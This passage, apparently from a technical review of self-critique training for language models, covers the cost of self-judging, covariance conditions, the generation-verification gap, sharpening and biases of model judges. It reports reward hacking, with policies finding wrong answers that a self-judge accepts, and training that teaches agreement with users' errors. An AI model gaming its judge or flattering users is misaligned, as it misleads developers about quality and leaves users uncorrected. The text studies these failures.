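RELC has more extra computation to make up for, because PPO with a lightweight classifier needs no language-model judge. Cao and colleagues compared the two methods on detoxification, with Llama 2 judging its own outputs, and counted the arithmetic operations in training, including the judge's. For the same number of operations, RELC produced less toxic text than PPO. This is the most direct evidence that self-critique can improve learning enough to justify its extra computation, although it covers only one task, with short texts and easily recognised faults. The count also leaves out waiting time, which can be considerable when the judge runs on another company's servers.

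Self-distillation can remove the judge from training. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) puts the rubric in the teacher's prompt instead of giving it to a judge. Seeing the rubric while answering was enough to raise a model's score by 31 to 46 points, and training passed on part of this improvement to the student, which never saw the rubric. The GRPO baseline generated 16 answers per prompt in each of five passes over the data, so it needed 80 judge calls per prompt, or about 1.0 million for the medical questions and 1.6 million for the science questions. Self-distillation needed no judge calls and generated one answer per prompt in each pass, which the teacher also had to process.

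Self-distillation and GRPO reached similar quality when the judge was GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive model. Self-distillation improved the average score by 6.1 points on medicine and 4.9 on science, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for GRPO. With a stronger judge, GRPO matched self-distillation on the medical questions and scored higher on science, 39.2 to 35.9.

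## When a model judges better than it writes

Faster learning is useful only if the judge's scores lead the policy towards better answers. No judge is always right, but for an idealised form of training, we can derive an exact condition for how good the judge has to be with a few lines of algebra.

### The covariance condition

Take a single prompt and a frozen judge. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the initial policy writes the answer *y*, $s(y)$ the judge's score for that answer, and $q(y)$ its true quality. Suppose that training maximises the average score minus a penalty for drifting away from the initial policy. The best possible policy under this objective has a standard form, which Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) use in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*:

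$$\pi_b(y) = \frac{\pi(y)\,e^{b\,s(y)}}{Z(b)}$$

Here $Z(b)$ is the sum of the numerators over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The number *b* is one divided by the weight of the penalty, so a weaker penalty means a larger *b*. At *b* = 0 the policy is unchanged, and as *b* grows, probability moves towards the answers with high scores.

The logarithm of $\pi_b(y)$ is $\log\pi(y) + b\,s(y) - \log Z(b)$, and its derivative is

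$$\frac{d}{db}\log \pi_b(y) = s(y) - E_b[s]$$

where $E_b$ is the average over answers from $\pi_b$. This is the advantage from the first section, without the division by the standard deviation. The average true quality is $Q(b) = \sum_y \pi_b(y)\,q(y)$, so

$$\frac{dQ}{db} = \sum_y \pi_b(y)\,q(y)\,\bigl(s(y) - E_b[s]\bigr) = E_b[q\,s] - E_b[q]\,E_b[s] = \mathrm{Cov}_b(s,q)$$

Pushing slightly harder therefore improves the answers if the covariance is positive, meaning that the policy's current answers tend to be better when they score higher. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general formula that also covers sampling several answers and choosing one by its score.

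Replacing *q* with *s* gives the rate at which the average score rises. This rate is the variance of *s* (its covariance with itself), which is never negative. The self-reward therefore goes up during training whether or not the answers improve, and a rising reward curve is not evidence that they have.

The covariance applies to answers to the same prompt. A judge might score answers to easy questions higher than answers to hard ones. Its scores would then correlate with quality over a whole dataset, but it might not be able to tell which of two answers to the same question is better. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so a model trained with it would learn nothing useful from such a judge.

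The condition can also hold at the start of training and fail later. Suppose a policy can give three answers to a prompt. A plain wrong answer has a probability of 50% and a score of 0, a correct answer has 49% and a score of 1, and an impressive wrong answer has 1% and a score of 2.

| *b* | Average score | Correct | Impressive but wrong | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 49% | 1% | +0.24 |
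| 1 | 0.78 | 70% | 4% | +0.16 |
| 2 | 1.01 | 78% | 12% | −0.01 |
| 4 | 1.51 | 47% | 52% | −0.24 |
| 6 | 1.89 | 11% | 89% | −0.10 |

At first, most of the probability moves from the plain wrong answer to the correct one. Once the average score passes 1, the correct answer scores below average, and further training makes it rarer even though the judge hasn't changed.

Khalaf and colleagues say that as optimisation gets stronger, true quality can improve steadily, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline steadily. Their theorem that quality changes direction at most once cannot hold as generally as they state it. If the example had a fourth answer that was correct, scored 3 and had an initial probability of one in a million, the share of correct answers would rise to 78%, fall to about 12% and then rise again. The first change of direction still matters most in practice,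 because the score keeps rising and the developer cannot tell from it that quality has started to fall.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes a similar failure in a traffic simulation. Training on an imperfect reward produced a policy that stops cars on on-ramps indefinitely, which human drivers rarely do. The reward had matched the true goal well enough on ordinary driving but was wrong about a kind of driving that the initial policy almost never produced.

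Real training departs from the formula because it uses only a sample of answers, and because an update for one prompt also changes the answers to others. If the judge changes during training, the scores change too, so a covariance measured at the start is even less useful for predicting later rounds.

### A judge as a filter

The simplest way to train on self-judgements is to keep the answers that pass and fine-tune the policy on them. Suppose the policy writes 100 answers, of which 40 are correct, and the judge passes 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. That gives 32 correct and 18 wrong answers, so 64% of the training data is correct. If the judge instead passes 50% of the correct answers and 70% of the wrong ones, the training data has 20 correct and 42 wrong answers. Only 32% of it is correct, compared with 40% of the policy's original answers, so training on it would make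 the policy worse.

The covariance between passing and being correct is the share of correct answers, times the share of wrong answers, times the difference between their pass rates. It is 0.4 × 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.12 for the first judge and −0.048 for the second. A filter helps exactly when the judge passes a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones.

A judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether filtering with it will improve the training data. If 40 of 100 answers are correct, a judge that rejects everything grades 60 correctly but leaves no training data. A judge that passes 90% of the correct answers and 70% of the wrong ones grades only 54 correctly, yet 46% of the answers it passes are correct, up from 40% before filtering.

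Filtering again with the first judge would raise the share of correct answers from 64% to 83% only if the judge's errors were independent each time. But the 18 wrong answers passed because they had some feature that the judge accepts, so they will probably pass again. The policy has also just trained on them.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this kind of comparison into a measure, the generation-verification gap:

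$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J\bigl(f[w(\hat u_g)]\bigr) - J(f)$$

Here *f* is the model that writes, *g* is the model that judges, and *J* is the average true quality of a set of answers. The function *w* converts the judge's score, $\hat u_g$, into a weight, and $f[w(\hat u_g)]$ denotes the writer's answers after this weighting. A filter gives weight 1 to answers that pass and 0 to the rest, so the first judge above has a gap of 64 − 40 = 24 points and the second a gap of about −8. In self-critique, *f* and *g* are the same model.

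For a single prompt, the gap equals the covariance of weight and quality divided by the average weight. The first judge passes half of the answers and has a covariance of 0.12, so the gap is 0.12 / 0.5, the same 24 points. The gap is the covariance condition applied to one large step instead of a tiny one.

A model that is right 99% of the time can have a gap of at most one percentage point. Song and colleagues therefore also report a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement. In the filter example, the relative gap is 24 / 60, or 40%.

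Measuring the gap before any training excludes gains that have nothing to do with judgement. When Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters were fine-tuned on answers they had approved, accuracy rose by more than the gap. The models had also learned to put their final answers in the required format, so the test marked fewer correct answers wrong.

### Which tasks and models show a gap

Song and colleagues tested 21 models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and many of the same models on other tasks. All were base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged each answer once. The table shows the results for the Qwen-2 family in percentage points.

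| Parameters | School maths: accuracy | Gap | Trivia: accuracy | Gap | Sudoku: accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2 | +0.2 | 6.5 | −0.1 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.8 | +1.3 | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 76.4 | +2.4 | 29.1 | +0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 81.7 | +2.5 | 41.5 | +0.3 | 8.8 | +17.0 |

The gaps in mathematics look small, but the larger models had less room to improve. Relative to that room, the gap rose from 0.4% for the smallest model to 20% for the largest. Under some methods of judging, this relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computing used in a model's original training.

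Song and colleagues conclude that small models cannot improve themselves this way, and name three whose gaps were zero or negative under nearly every form of judgement. Their results table shows this only for Qwen-1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. The other two, the smallest Qwen-2 and Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, had positive gaps under most forms, though these were often tiny.

The form of the judgement mattered a great deal. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 lost 5.6 points when it selected answers by how likely it was to reply "Correct", but gained 1.8 when it wrote a short justification before its verdict. Different forms also caught different errors. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2 had a gap of 5.5 points when it kept only the answers that passed all of three forms, compared with 2.0 to 4.7 for each form alone.

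On trivia questions from the Natural Questions collection, every model's gap was below one point, and many were negative. This makes sense because a model that misremembers who wrote a book relies on the same faulty memory when it checks the answer. However, the trivia results are based on the probability of "Correct", which was the less reliable form of grading in mathematics, so they may understate what a model could do if it reasoned first.

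A task can be easy to check in theory, yet a particular model may still gain nothing from checking its own answers. Sudoku on a four-by-four grid is an example, since checking a solution only requires making sure that no row, column or quadrant repeats a number. Of the Qwen-2 models, only the largest benefited, and its accuracy almost tripled after selection. The largest Qwen-1.5 and Llama 3.1 models also gained something, while Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters got slightly worse. Song and colleagues suggest that models see many examples of people checking mathematics during their original training but few of people checking Sudoku, though this is a guess after the fact.

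All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer small models may well have gaps where these had none. When Song and colleagues paired different models, a stronger judge widened the gap but a stronger writer narrowed it, presumably because better writers make subtler mistakes. The gap also narrows gradually when a policy trains against a frozen judge, since only the policy improves.

The gap also shrinks when a model trains on the answers it approves. Song and colleagues did this repeatedly with Qwen-1.5 models, and on GSM8K the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. It shrank about equally fast in the models with 7 and 72 billion parameters. Over these rounds, the smallest model became more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts, so it was losing correct answers that it rarely wrote.

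To find the cause of the loss, they replaced the self-judge. The loss disappeared when they filtered answers with the true labels, but remained when they used the 72-billion-parameter model as the judge. Even this better judge approved wrong answers on some questions, and training concentrated the policy's outputs on those answers.

### Sharpening

The policy could already write every answer that passes the filter, and the judge has no information that the policy lacks, so it is puzzling that self-critique can help at all. Huang and colleagues propose that a model contains knowledge it doesn't use when it writes, and that self-training only makes this knowledge easier to reach. In this process, which they call sharpening, the policy concentrates on the answers with the highest self-reward.

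One simple self-reward is the log-probability that the initial model assigns to the whole answer. The model can fail to produce its most probable answer because it writes one token at a time. Suppose it begins with word A with probability 0.6 and word B with probability 0.4. The best continuation has a probability of 0.4 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, starts with A and gives an answer with a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. It misses the answer that starts with B, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

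A model can be better at rating answers than at finding them, even when it uses the same probabilities for both. Computing the probability of a given answer only requires multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, while finding the most probable answer can require searching through an enormous number of continuations.

With this self-reward, the trained policy $\pi_b$ is the initial policy raised to the power 1 + *b* and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The first rises to 66% at *b* = 1 and to 87% at *b* = 3. This is a large improvement if the first answer is correct, but if the second is correct, its probability falls from 30% to 24% and then to 11%, and the model gives the same wrong answer more often.

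Sharpening cannot raise the probability of an answer that starts at zero. In this sense it adds no facts, so a model that never learned a person's date of birth cannot get it by grading its own guesses. Rare answers are also a problem in practice. If the policy writes the correct answer once in a thousand attempts, 50 samples will include it only about 5% of the time, and the rest of the time the judge has no correct answer to pick. Huang and colleagues prove that fine-tuning on the best of several samples works when the initial model gives good answers enough probability. They also show that reinforcement learning can relax this requirement if it deliberately explores unusual answers.

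The researchers drew 50 answers per question from seven models on six tasks and kept the answer with the highest probability, which often beat greedy decoding. For one small model, Phi-3.5-Mini, correct solutions to a set of competition math problems had noticeably higher probabilities than incorrect ones, which is the positive covariance the method needs. Fine-tuning on the selected answers also improved results for some of the models, so a developer can generate the extra samples once, during training, instead of every time someone asks a question.

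*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, warns that some of the gains others report from such rewards may come from contamination, which occurs when test questions are already in the model's training data. A model would be confident about solutions it has seen, so rewarding its confidence would recover memorised answers. The same concern applies to some rewards based on majority votes, which a later section covers.

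### Spotting, explaining and fixing errors

A model that can tell good answers from bad ones may still be unable to say what is wrong with the bad ones. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) separated these abilities in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They fine-tuned five OpenAI models of different capability to summarise a given aspect of a text, predict whether a summary had flaws, and write critiques of it. Each model learned all the tasks together, so it had the same knowledge when writing as when judging.

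They measured writing by the average quality of a single answer. To measure recognition, they had the model write two answers to the same question and select the one it judged less likely to be flawed. To measure explanation, they had the model critique both answers, asked people to rate how valid and serious the criticisms were, and selected the answer with the less serious criticism. Answers selected either way were generally better than a single answer, except on tasks the model could not do at all.

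On summaries, selection by recognition worked better than selection by critique, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. The same was true of 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle, but selection by critique did better on addition and multiple-choice reading questions. Saunders and colleagues interpret the summary result to mean that models can detect flaws they don't put into words. A score can reflect those flaws, but RELC and other methods that need the judge to name the faulty phrase may miss some of them.

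The critique measurement involved people, so it doesn't show how well a model would do if it acted on its critiques on its own. The measure of quality was also unreliable. Without help, people found flaws in 54% of one set of model-written summaries, but they found flaws in 78% when shown the model's critiques.

Saunders and colleagues also asked the models to revise their summaries. The larger models improved them, but the smaller ones had little success. Writing a critique first helped only when the model chose the best of several critiques, but even then, generating several revisions and picking one seemed to work at least as well.

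Self-correction looked worse in reasoning tasks. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang, Xinyun Chen and colleagues found that when models reviewed and revised their own reasoning without outside feedback, accuracy often fell. Some earlier studies that reported success had used the true answers to decide when to stop revising, which kept the models from changing correct answers.

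Revision is harder than filtering. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and in reviewing its work it spoils one in ten of its correct answers. That lowers its accuracy by 8 percentage points. To break even, it has to repair 40% of its wrong answers, which are mostly on questions it finds difficult. A filter with the same judgement could drop the doubtful answers instead of repairing them.

The 2023 finding no longer describes what models can do, given later reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. They learned from verifiable rewards in mathematics and programming. A model that notices and fixes a mistake halfway through an answer is more likely to earn such a reward, so training reinforces checking as part of writing. But the finding concerned models without outside feedback, and these models learned to check their work from an outside reward. The effect on the generation-verification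 gap is also uncertain. The judge has become stronger, but a policy that already checks its work leaves fewer obvious errors for a separate judgement to catch.

Developers can also train the judgement directly. *LaSeR* (2025) computes a self-score from the probability that the model assigns to a preselected token at the end of its answer. During training with verifiable rewards, an extra term pushes this score towards the verifier's reward. The paper reports that the model then judges its own answers with high accuracy and can use the scores to choose among several attempts. This accuracy again comes from outside checks, so it is less certain to hold on tasks without them. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence.

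### A test in reinforcement learning

Measurements of the gap use a fixed set of answers, but a model's answers keep changing during reinforcement learning. Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), who ran the *RLSR* experiment on simple integrals, also tested self-judgement on Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 19, one solution is (7 × 3) − 2. Checking this solution takes one line of arithmetic, which is easier than searching for it.

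The policy was a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, and a frozen copy of it judged its answers as correct or incorrect. The judge saw only the final answer, so that the policy's commentary could not influence the judgment. A separate program checked the same answers to measure the judge's errors, but its results did not affect the reward.

Simonds and colleagues tried four judging prompts. Early in training, the judge rejected nearly all wrong answers under all four. Later, the policy found wrong answers that the judge accepted under the three less explicit prompts. The self-reward then diverged from the true success rate, and results on test problems were poor. The table of three answers shows the same shift with an invented example, while these exploits came from actual training. All four prompts would have looked good if the judge had been tested only before training.

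The fourth and most explicit prompt kept working to the end of the run. Performance rose by about 20% over the starting model, about as much as when the checking program supplied the reward. A self-judge can therefore replace an automatic check on a task where checking is easy, but the developers needed the automatic check to find out which prompt worked.

Simonds and colleagues also report that the judge in the integral experiment gradually passed more of the wrong solutions during training. Even if it had passed 20% of them instead of about 10%, the covariance between its grades and solution quality would have stayed strongly positive.

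They then built a closed loop in which the same Qwen model wrote practice problems, solved them, and trained on verdicts from a frozen copy of itself. It scored 43% on the qualifying exam of the 2025 MIT Integration Bee, an integral-solving competition, which they report as an 8% improvement over the original model. They note that this beats GPT-4o's 42%, but the exam has only 20 problems, so a one-point lead means very little.

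The score eventually stopped rising, and the researchers suspect that the frozen judge had become the limit. Under the sharpening explanation, the policy may instead have used up the correct solutions it could already find. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but a better judge could help do so, because it would raise the score further only if the judge was the limit.

A further run, with GPT-4o as the judge, gives some support to the first explanation. The policy was a different Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, which had already learned to reason from DeepSeek's outputs. Its score on the exam rose from 50% to 67% and was still improving when the researchers stopped because of the cost. GPT-4o itself scored only 42%, yet its verdicts were good enough to improve a policy that already scored higher. It was also harder to fool than the Qwen judge and less sensitive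 to the wording of the prompt. The comparison between the judges isn't clean because the policy changed too, but the run does show that a judge's own score on a task can be a poor measure of how much a policy can learn from its verdicts.

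## Biases in a model's judgement of its own answers

A judge that prefers better answers overall can still favour some for reasons unrelated to quality. The most studied bias of this kind is self-preference, a judge's tendency to score its own text above other text of equal quality. In self-critique training, the judge usually compares answers that all came from the same policy, so an equal bonus for its own text would not change their ranking. How much harm self-preference does in training therefore depends on its cause.

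### Recognition and familiarity

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 each summarised 1,000 news articles from XSUM and 1,000 from CNN/DailyMail. Each model then compared its own summaries with those by people and by the other models. In some comparisons it had to choose the better summary, and in others the one it had written.

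GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, and all three models tended to prefer their own. The study had no human ratings of quality, but the bias shows up when two models judge the same pair of summaries, one written by each. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 agreed about the summaries, their preferences for their own would add up to 1 (for example, 0.7 and 0.3), but the sums were above 1.

Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on examples from 500 articles, which raised the models' accuracy at recognising their own summaries above 90%. The models' preference for their own summaries rose roughly in line with that accuracy, though the researchers accept that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. When the researchers swapped the names on the summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name on XSUM, but the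 swap made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail or for Llama 2.

Familiarity is another possible cause. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of *n* tokens, where $p_t$ is the probability the model gives to token *t*,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\log p_t\Bigr)$$

A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) had eight models from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, judge the answer pairs from 33,000 of the site's dialogues. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time. When people preferred the other answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models. Three of the models undervalued their own answers.

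This measure may exaggerate the bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 comparisons, so a fair number of the other 278 were probably close calls or careless votes.

Most of the judges for which Wataoka and colleagues could compute perplexity favoured low-perplexity text more than people did. At a given perplexity, most of them treated their own text and other models' text about the same. On this evidence, self-preference is mainly a preference for text that is predictable to the judge. But the researchers could not compute perplexity for GPT-4, the judge with the strongest bias. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) later found in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that self-preference was more strongly associated with self-recognition and answer length than with perplexity.

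### Deserved and undeserved preference

A judge that prefers its own answers may be right. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using mathematics problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions and short programs, all of which have checkable answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The researchers then looked at the questions on which exactly one of the two answers was correct.

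When Qwen 2.5 72B chose its own answer to one of these mathematics problems, that answer was correct 96.57% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other answer was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time on the mathematics problems and 73% of the time on the knowledge questions.

Both results can hold because a strong model's answer is rarely the wrong one. If the model is right on 96 of 100 such questions, a judge that always chose the model's answer, without reading either one, would be correct 96% of the time. The 96.57% therefore reflects the model's skill at answering as much as its skill at judging, and the 86% is the better measure of its judgement.

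The 86% figure also matters for training. The models wrote their answers by greedy decoding, so a judge's "own" answer was close to its most typical one. When a policy usually writes a wrong answer and occasionally a correct one, a self-judge has to reject the typical answer, which these judges mostly failed to do.

### Results from newer models

Pombal and colleagues tested whether precise criteria remove a judge's bias toward its own answers. They measured how often the judge marked a criterion as met when the answer had failed it. They then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for unrelated models' answers, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. To determine which criteria an answer had failed, they used automatic checks for instruction-following and programming, and a majority vote of five models as a proxy for medical answers.

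| Judge | Instruction-following | Programming | Medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen 3, 235 billion parameters | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

GPT-5 judged 97% of the programming criteria correctly, so the ratio of 20 compares two small error rates. The difficulty of spotting GPT-5's mistakes explains only part of the ratio, which fell to between 7 and 15 when the researchers compared answers of similar difficulty for the judges. On the medical answers, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points too many out of 100, relative to how it scored the other models.

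Other studies find less self-preference. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reviews the recent work and describes the effect as real but small, uneven between models and mostly a matter of style. In one study it covers, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), Yang, Hu and colleagues gave 20 judges pairs of texts of equal quality. Eight favoured their own text and nine favoured the other text. The review also reports that in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), only about half of the earlier cases of self-preference remained after a comparison with the judge's general voting habits.

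The newest models tested show little sign of favouring work from their own maker or family. *The Quiet Bundling* reports that, in a trial of coding agents, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 did not review their own company's code more favourably. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that telling that model or Opus 4.6 that Claude wrote a transcript changed the score by less than 0.2 points out of 10. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), the models 5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5 graded each other's answers against a rubric. Both gave Sonnet 5 the higher average, but Luna's margin was wider (0.012 on a scale of 0 to 1, against 0.003), which is the opposite of self-preference. The experiment used only one model per family, so it cannot rule out the bias in general.

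Whether a model rates its answer in the same conversation that produced it can matter more than whether it is told who wrote the answer. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models wrote fixes for software problems and then rated whether the fixes were correct. When a model rated its fix in a new conversation, the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen working fix is rated above a failing one, was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the model rated the fix later in the same conversation and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the fix in one response. For fixes by another model, it stayed at 0.99 in every format. Telling the model doing the rating who had written the code typically changed its average ratings by less than half a point out of 10.

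### What training does with each bias

A fixed bonus for the policy's own text has no effect when all the answers being compared come from the policy, because it raises every score equally. When a program compares the policy's answers with those of a human or a stronger model, as *QUEST* did with its teacher's reports, the bonus lets the policy win comparisons it should lose. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to make reward hacking start sooner. If it does, the cause would have to be a part of the bias that varies among the policy's own answers.

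The leniency that Khullar and colleagues found raised the ratings of failing fixes more than those of working ones, narrowing the gap between them. For example, a working fix might get 8 and a failing one 3 in a new conversation, but 8 and 6 in the original one. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which restores the size of the gap but also enlarges any noise in the ratings. Most self-critique training avoids this problem because the program copies each answer into a separate judging prompt. Self-Guide's agents are more exposed to it because they label their own steps in the middle of an attempt.

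Familiarity doesn't cancel either, because some of a policy's answers are more typical than others. Let the judge be a frozen copy of the initial policy $\pi$, and suppose that its score is the true quality plus a bonus for probable text, $s(y) = q(y) + c\log\pi(y)$. Among answers of equal length, the most probable has the lowest perplexity. Putting this score into the formula for the trained policy gives

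$$\pi_b(y) \propto \pi(y)^{1+bc}\, e^{b\,q(y)}$$

The bias sharpens the policy regardless of the answers' quality. Among equally good answers, it has the same effect as rewarding log-probability alone, as in the previous section, but with *bc* in place of *b*.

A better but rarer answer becomes more likely relative to the common one only if its lead in quality exceeds *c* times the natural logarithm of how many times rarer it is. The lead must exceed 1.1*c* for an answer 3 times rarer and 3*c* for one 20 times rarer. Training harder doesn't lower this threshold, because *b* drops out of the comparison. The unusual good answers, which the policy has most to learn from, therefore need the largest lead.

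Even a slight bias towards length can have a large effect. Suppose four answers are equally good and have 100, 200, 300 and 400 words, and the judge adds a tenth of a point per hundred words. The scores might be 4.0, 4.1, 4.2 and 4.3, which GRPO would convert to advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. A bias of a hundredth of a point per hundred words would give the same advantages, because GRPO rescales the differences between scores. The pressure continues as answers grow, since long answers are then compared with other long answers, and it lasts for as long as the judge rewards extra words. In practice, noise and real differences in quality would dilute the effect. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) measures this bias by comparing how often judges and people prefer the longer of two answers. This is a better test than the judge's preference alone, since longer answers are sometimes better.

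A judge that cannot check a claim may similarly give more credit for confident wording, scoring "the treaty dates from 1648" above "the treaty probably dates from 1648". Training would then remove the "probably" whether or not the policy's dates are reliable, and readers would lose a useful warning. A judge can also favour caveats. In an example from Wataoka and colleagues, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 preferred its own answer, which began by explaining that a language model cannot see physical objects, while the human voter and GPT-3.5 preferred a plain list. A policy trained on GPT-4's verdict would learn to add the disclaimer.

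Agreement with the user is harder to separate from quality. Suppose the opinions that users state in their prompts are right 70% of the time. Answers that agree with those opinions deserve higher scores, but a judge that favours agreement will also reward answers that repeat the user's mistake in the other 30% of cases. Because the policy uses the same weights for every prompt, it may learn to agree whether or not the user is right, which harms the users who most need correcting. Strong judges may be less prone to a related fault. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 was already close to the maximum score in tests of bandwagon bias, the tendency to go along with an opinion because others are said to hold it.

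### Shared blind spots

A judge without any of these preferences can still grade wrongly because it shares the policy's factual errors. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It writes "Sydney" in four of five answers and "Canberra" in one. As the judge, it makes the same mistake and gives each Sydney answer 5 and the Canberra answer 2. The mean is 4.4 and the standard deviation 1.2, so each Sydney answer has an advantage of +0.5 and the Canberra answer has −2. The update therefore discourages the only correct answer more strongly than it encourages any of the wrong ones.

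Averaging several judgements doesn't help, because they all share the same error. Self-critique does the most damage when the model is confident in a wrong answer. If the model is unsure and gives both cities a 4, the advantages are zero, so the policy still gives the correct answer occasionally.

A different model might know the right answer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. They started from a measure called error consistency:

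$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}} - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1 - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\mathrm{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. Two models with 90% accuracy would match on 82% of questions if their errors were unrelated (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they match on 94%, κ is 0.12 / 0.18, or about 0.67. They are then both wrong on 7 questions in 100, and each is wrong alone on 3. If one model judges the other's answers by relying on its own knowledge, it would miss up to 7 of the other's 10 errors. A judge with unrelated errors would miss about 1.

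If the judge and the writer are wrong in different ways, the judge might still reject the writer's answer. The researchers' measure, CAPA, therefore counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

Goel and colleagues had 9 judges mark the free-text answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without seeing the solutions. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Similar models also tend to be similarly accurate, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In one case, a Qwen judge with 72 billion parameters marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small model scored 41% and the larger one 51%.

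Using another company's model as the judge therefore helps only to the extent that the two models make different errors. Among 130 models on a public leaderboard from 2025 or earlier, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Goel and colleagues do not claim to have shown that similarity causes judges to give higher marks.

Their other experiment gives a reason to look for a judge whose errors differ from the model's. They trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, and the stronger model gained more when the two were less similar. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy.

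A panel of judges can also be biased. *Judging the Judges* (2026) trains policies on rubric scores from several models and warns that combining the scores reduces each judge's individual quirks but not the biases they share. Its filter also discards answers on which the judges disagree, even though one judge may have correctly spotted a danger the others missed. Comparing judges won't reveal a bias they all have, as *M-GATE* (2026) points out about its own three-judge panel.

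### Corrections to the judging prompt

Developers can remove some of these biases without changing the judge's weights. The simplest fix is to have the model judge the answer in a separate conversation from the one that produced it. This was enough to remove the bias in the software experiment by Khullar and colleagues.

The order in which answers are shown can also bias the judge. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the two summaries in a pair, GPT-4 reversed its preference 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%. Chen and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdicts conflicted. This removes the false signal but doubles the computation, and a judge as inconsistent as Llama 2 would produce mostly ties. Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference in pairwise judging than with rubrics, perhaps because a judge can more easily recognize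 its own text next to text from another source. This matters less in self-critique training, where both answers are the policy's own.

Narrower criteria help to some extent. In the medical tests, self-preference was weaker on criteria about following instructions than on criteria about communication. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* found no advantage for long answers when the judges used a rubric. But precise criteria don't guarantee impartial grading, since GPT-5's ratio of 20 came from criteria as definite as whether a program passes a particular test.

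Asking the judge to reason before grading has given mixed results. Chen and colleagues found that it made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers, especially in mathematics and programming. Models trained for long reasoning improved further. Khullar and colleagues found no consistent benefit from a larger reasoning budget, and neither did Pombal and colleagues on instruction-following. A possible explanation is that reasoning helps when the judge can solve the problem itself, as in mathematics.

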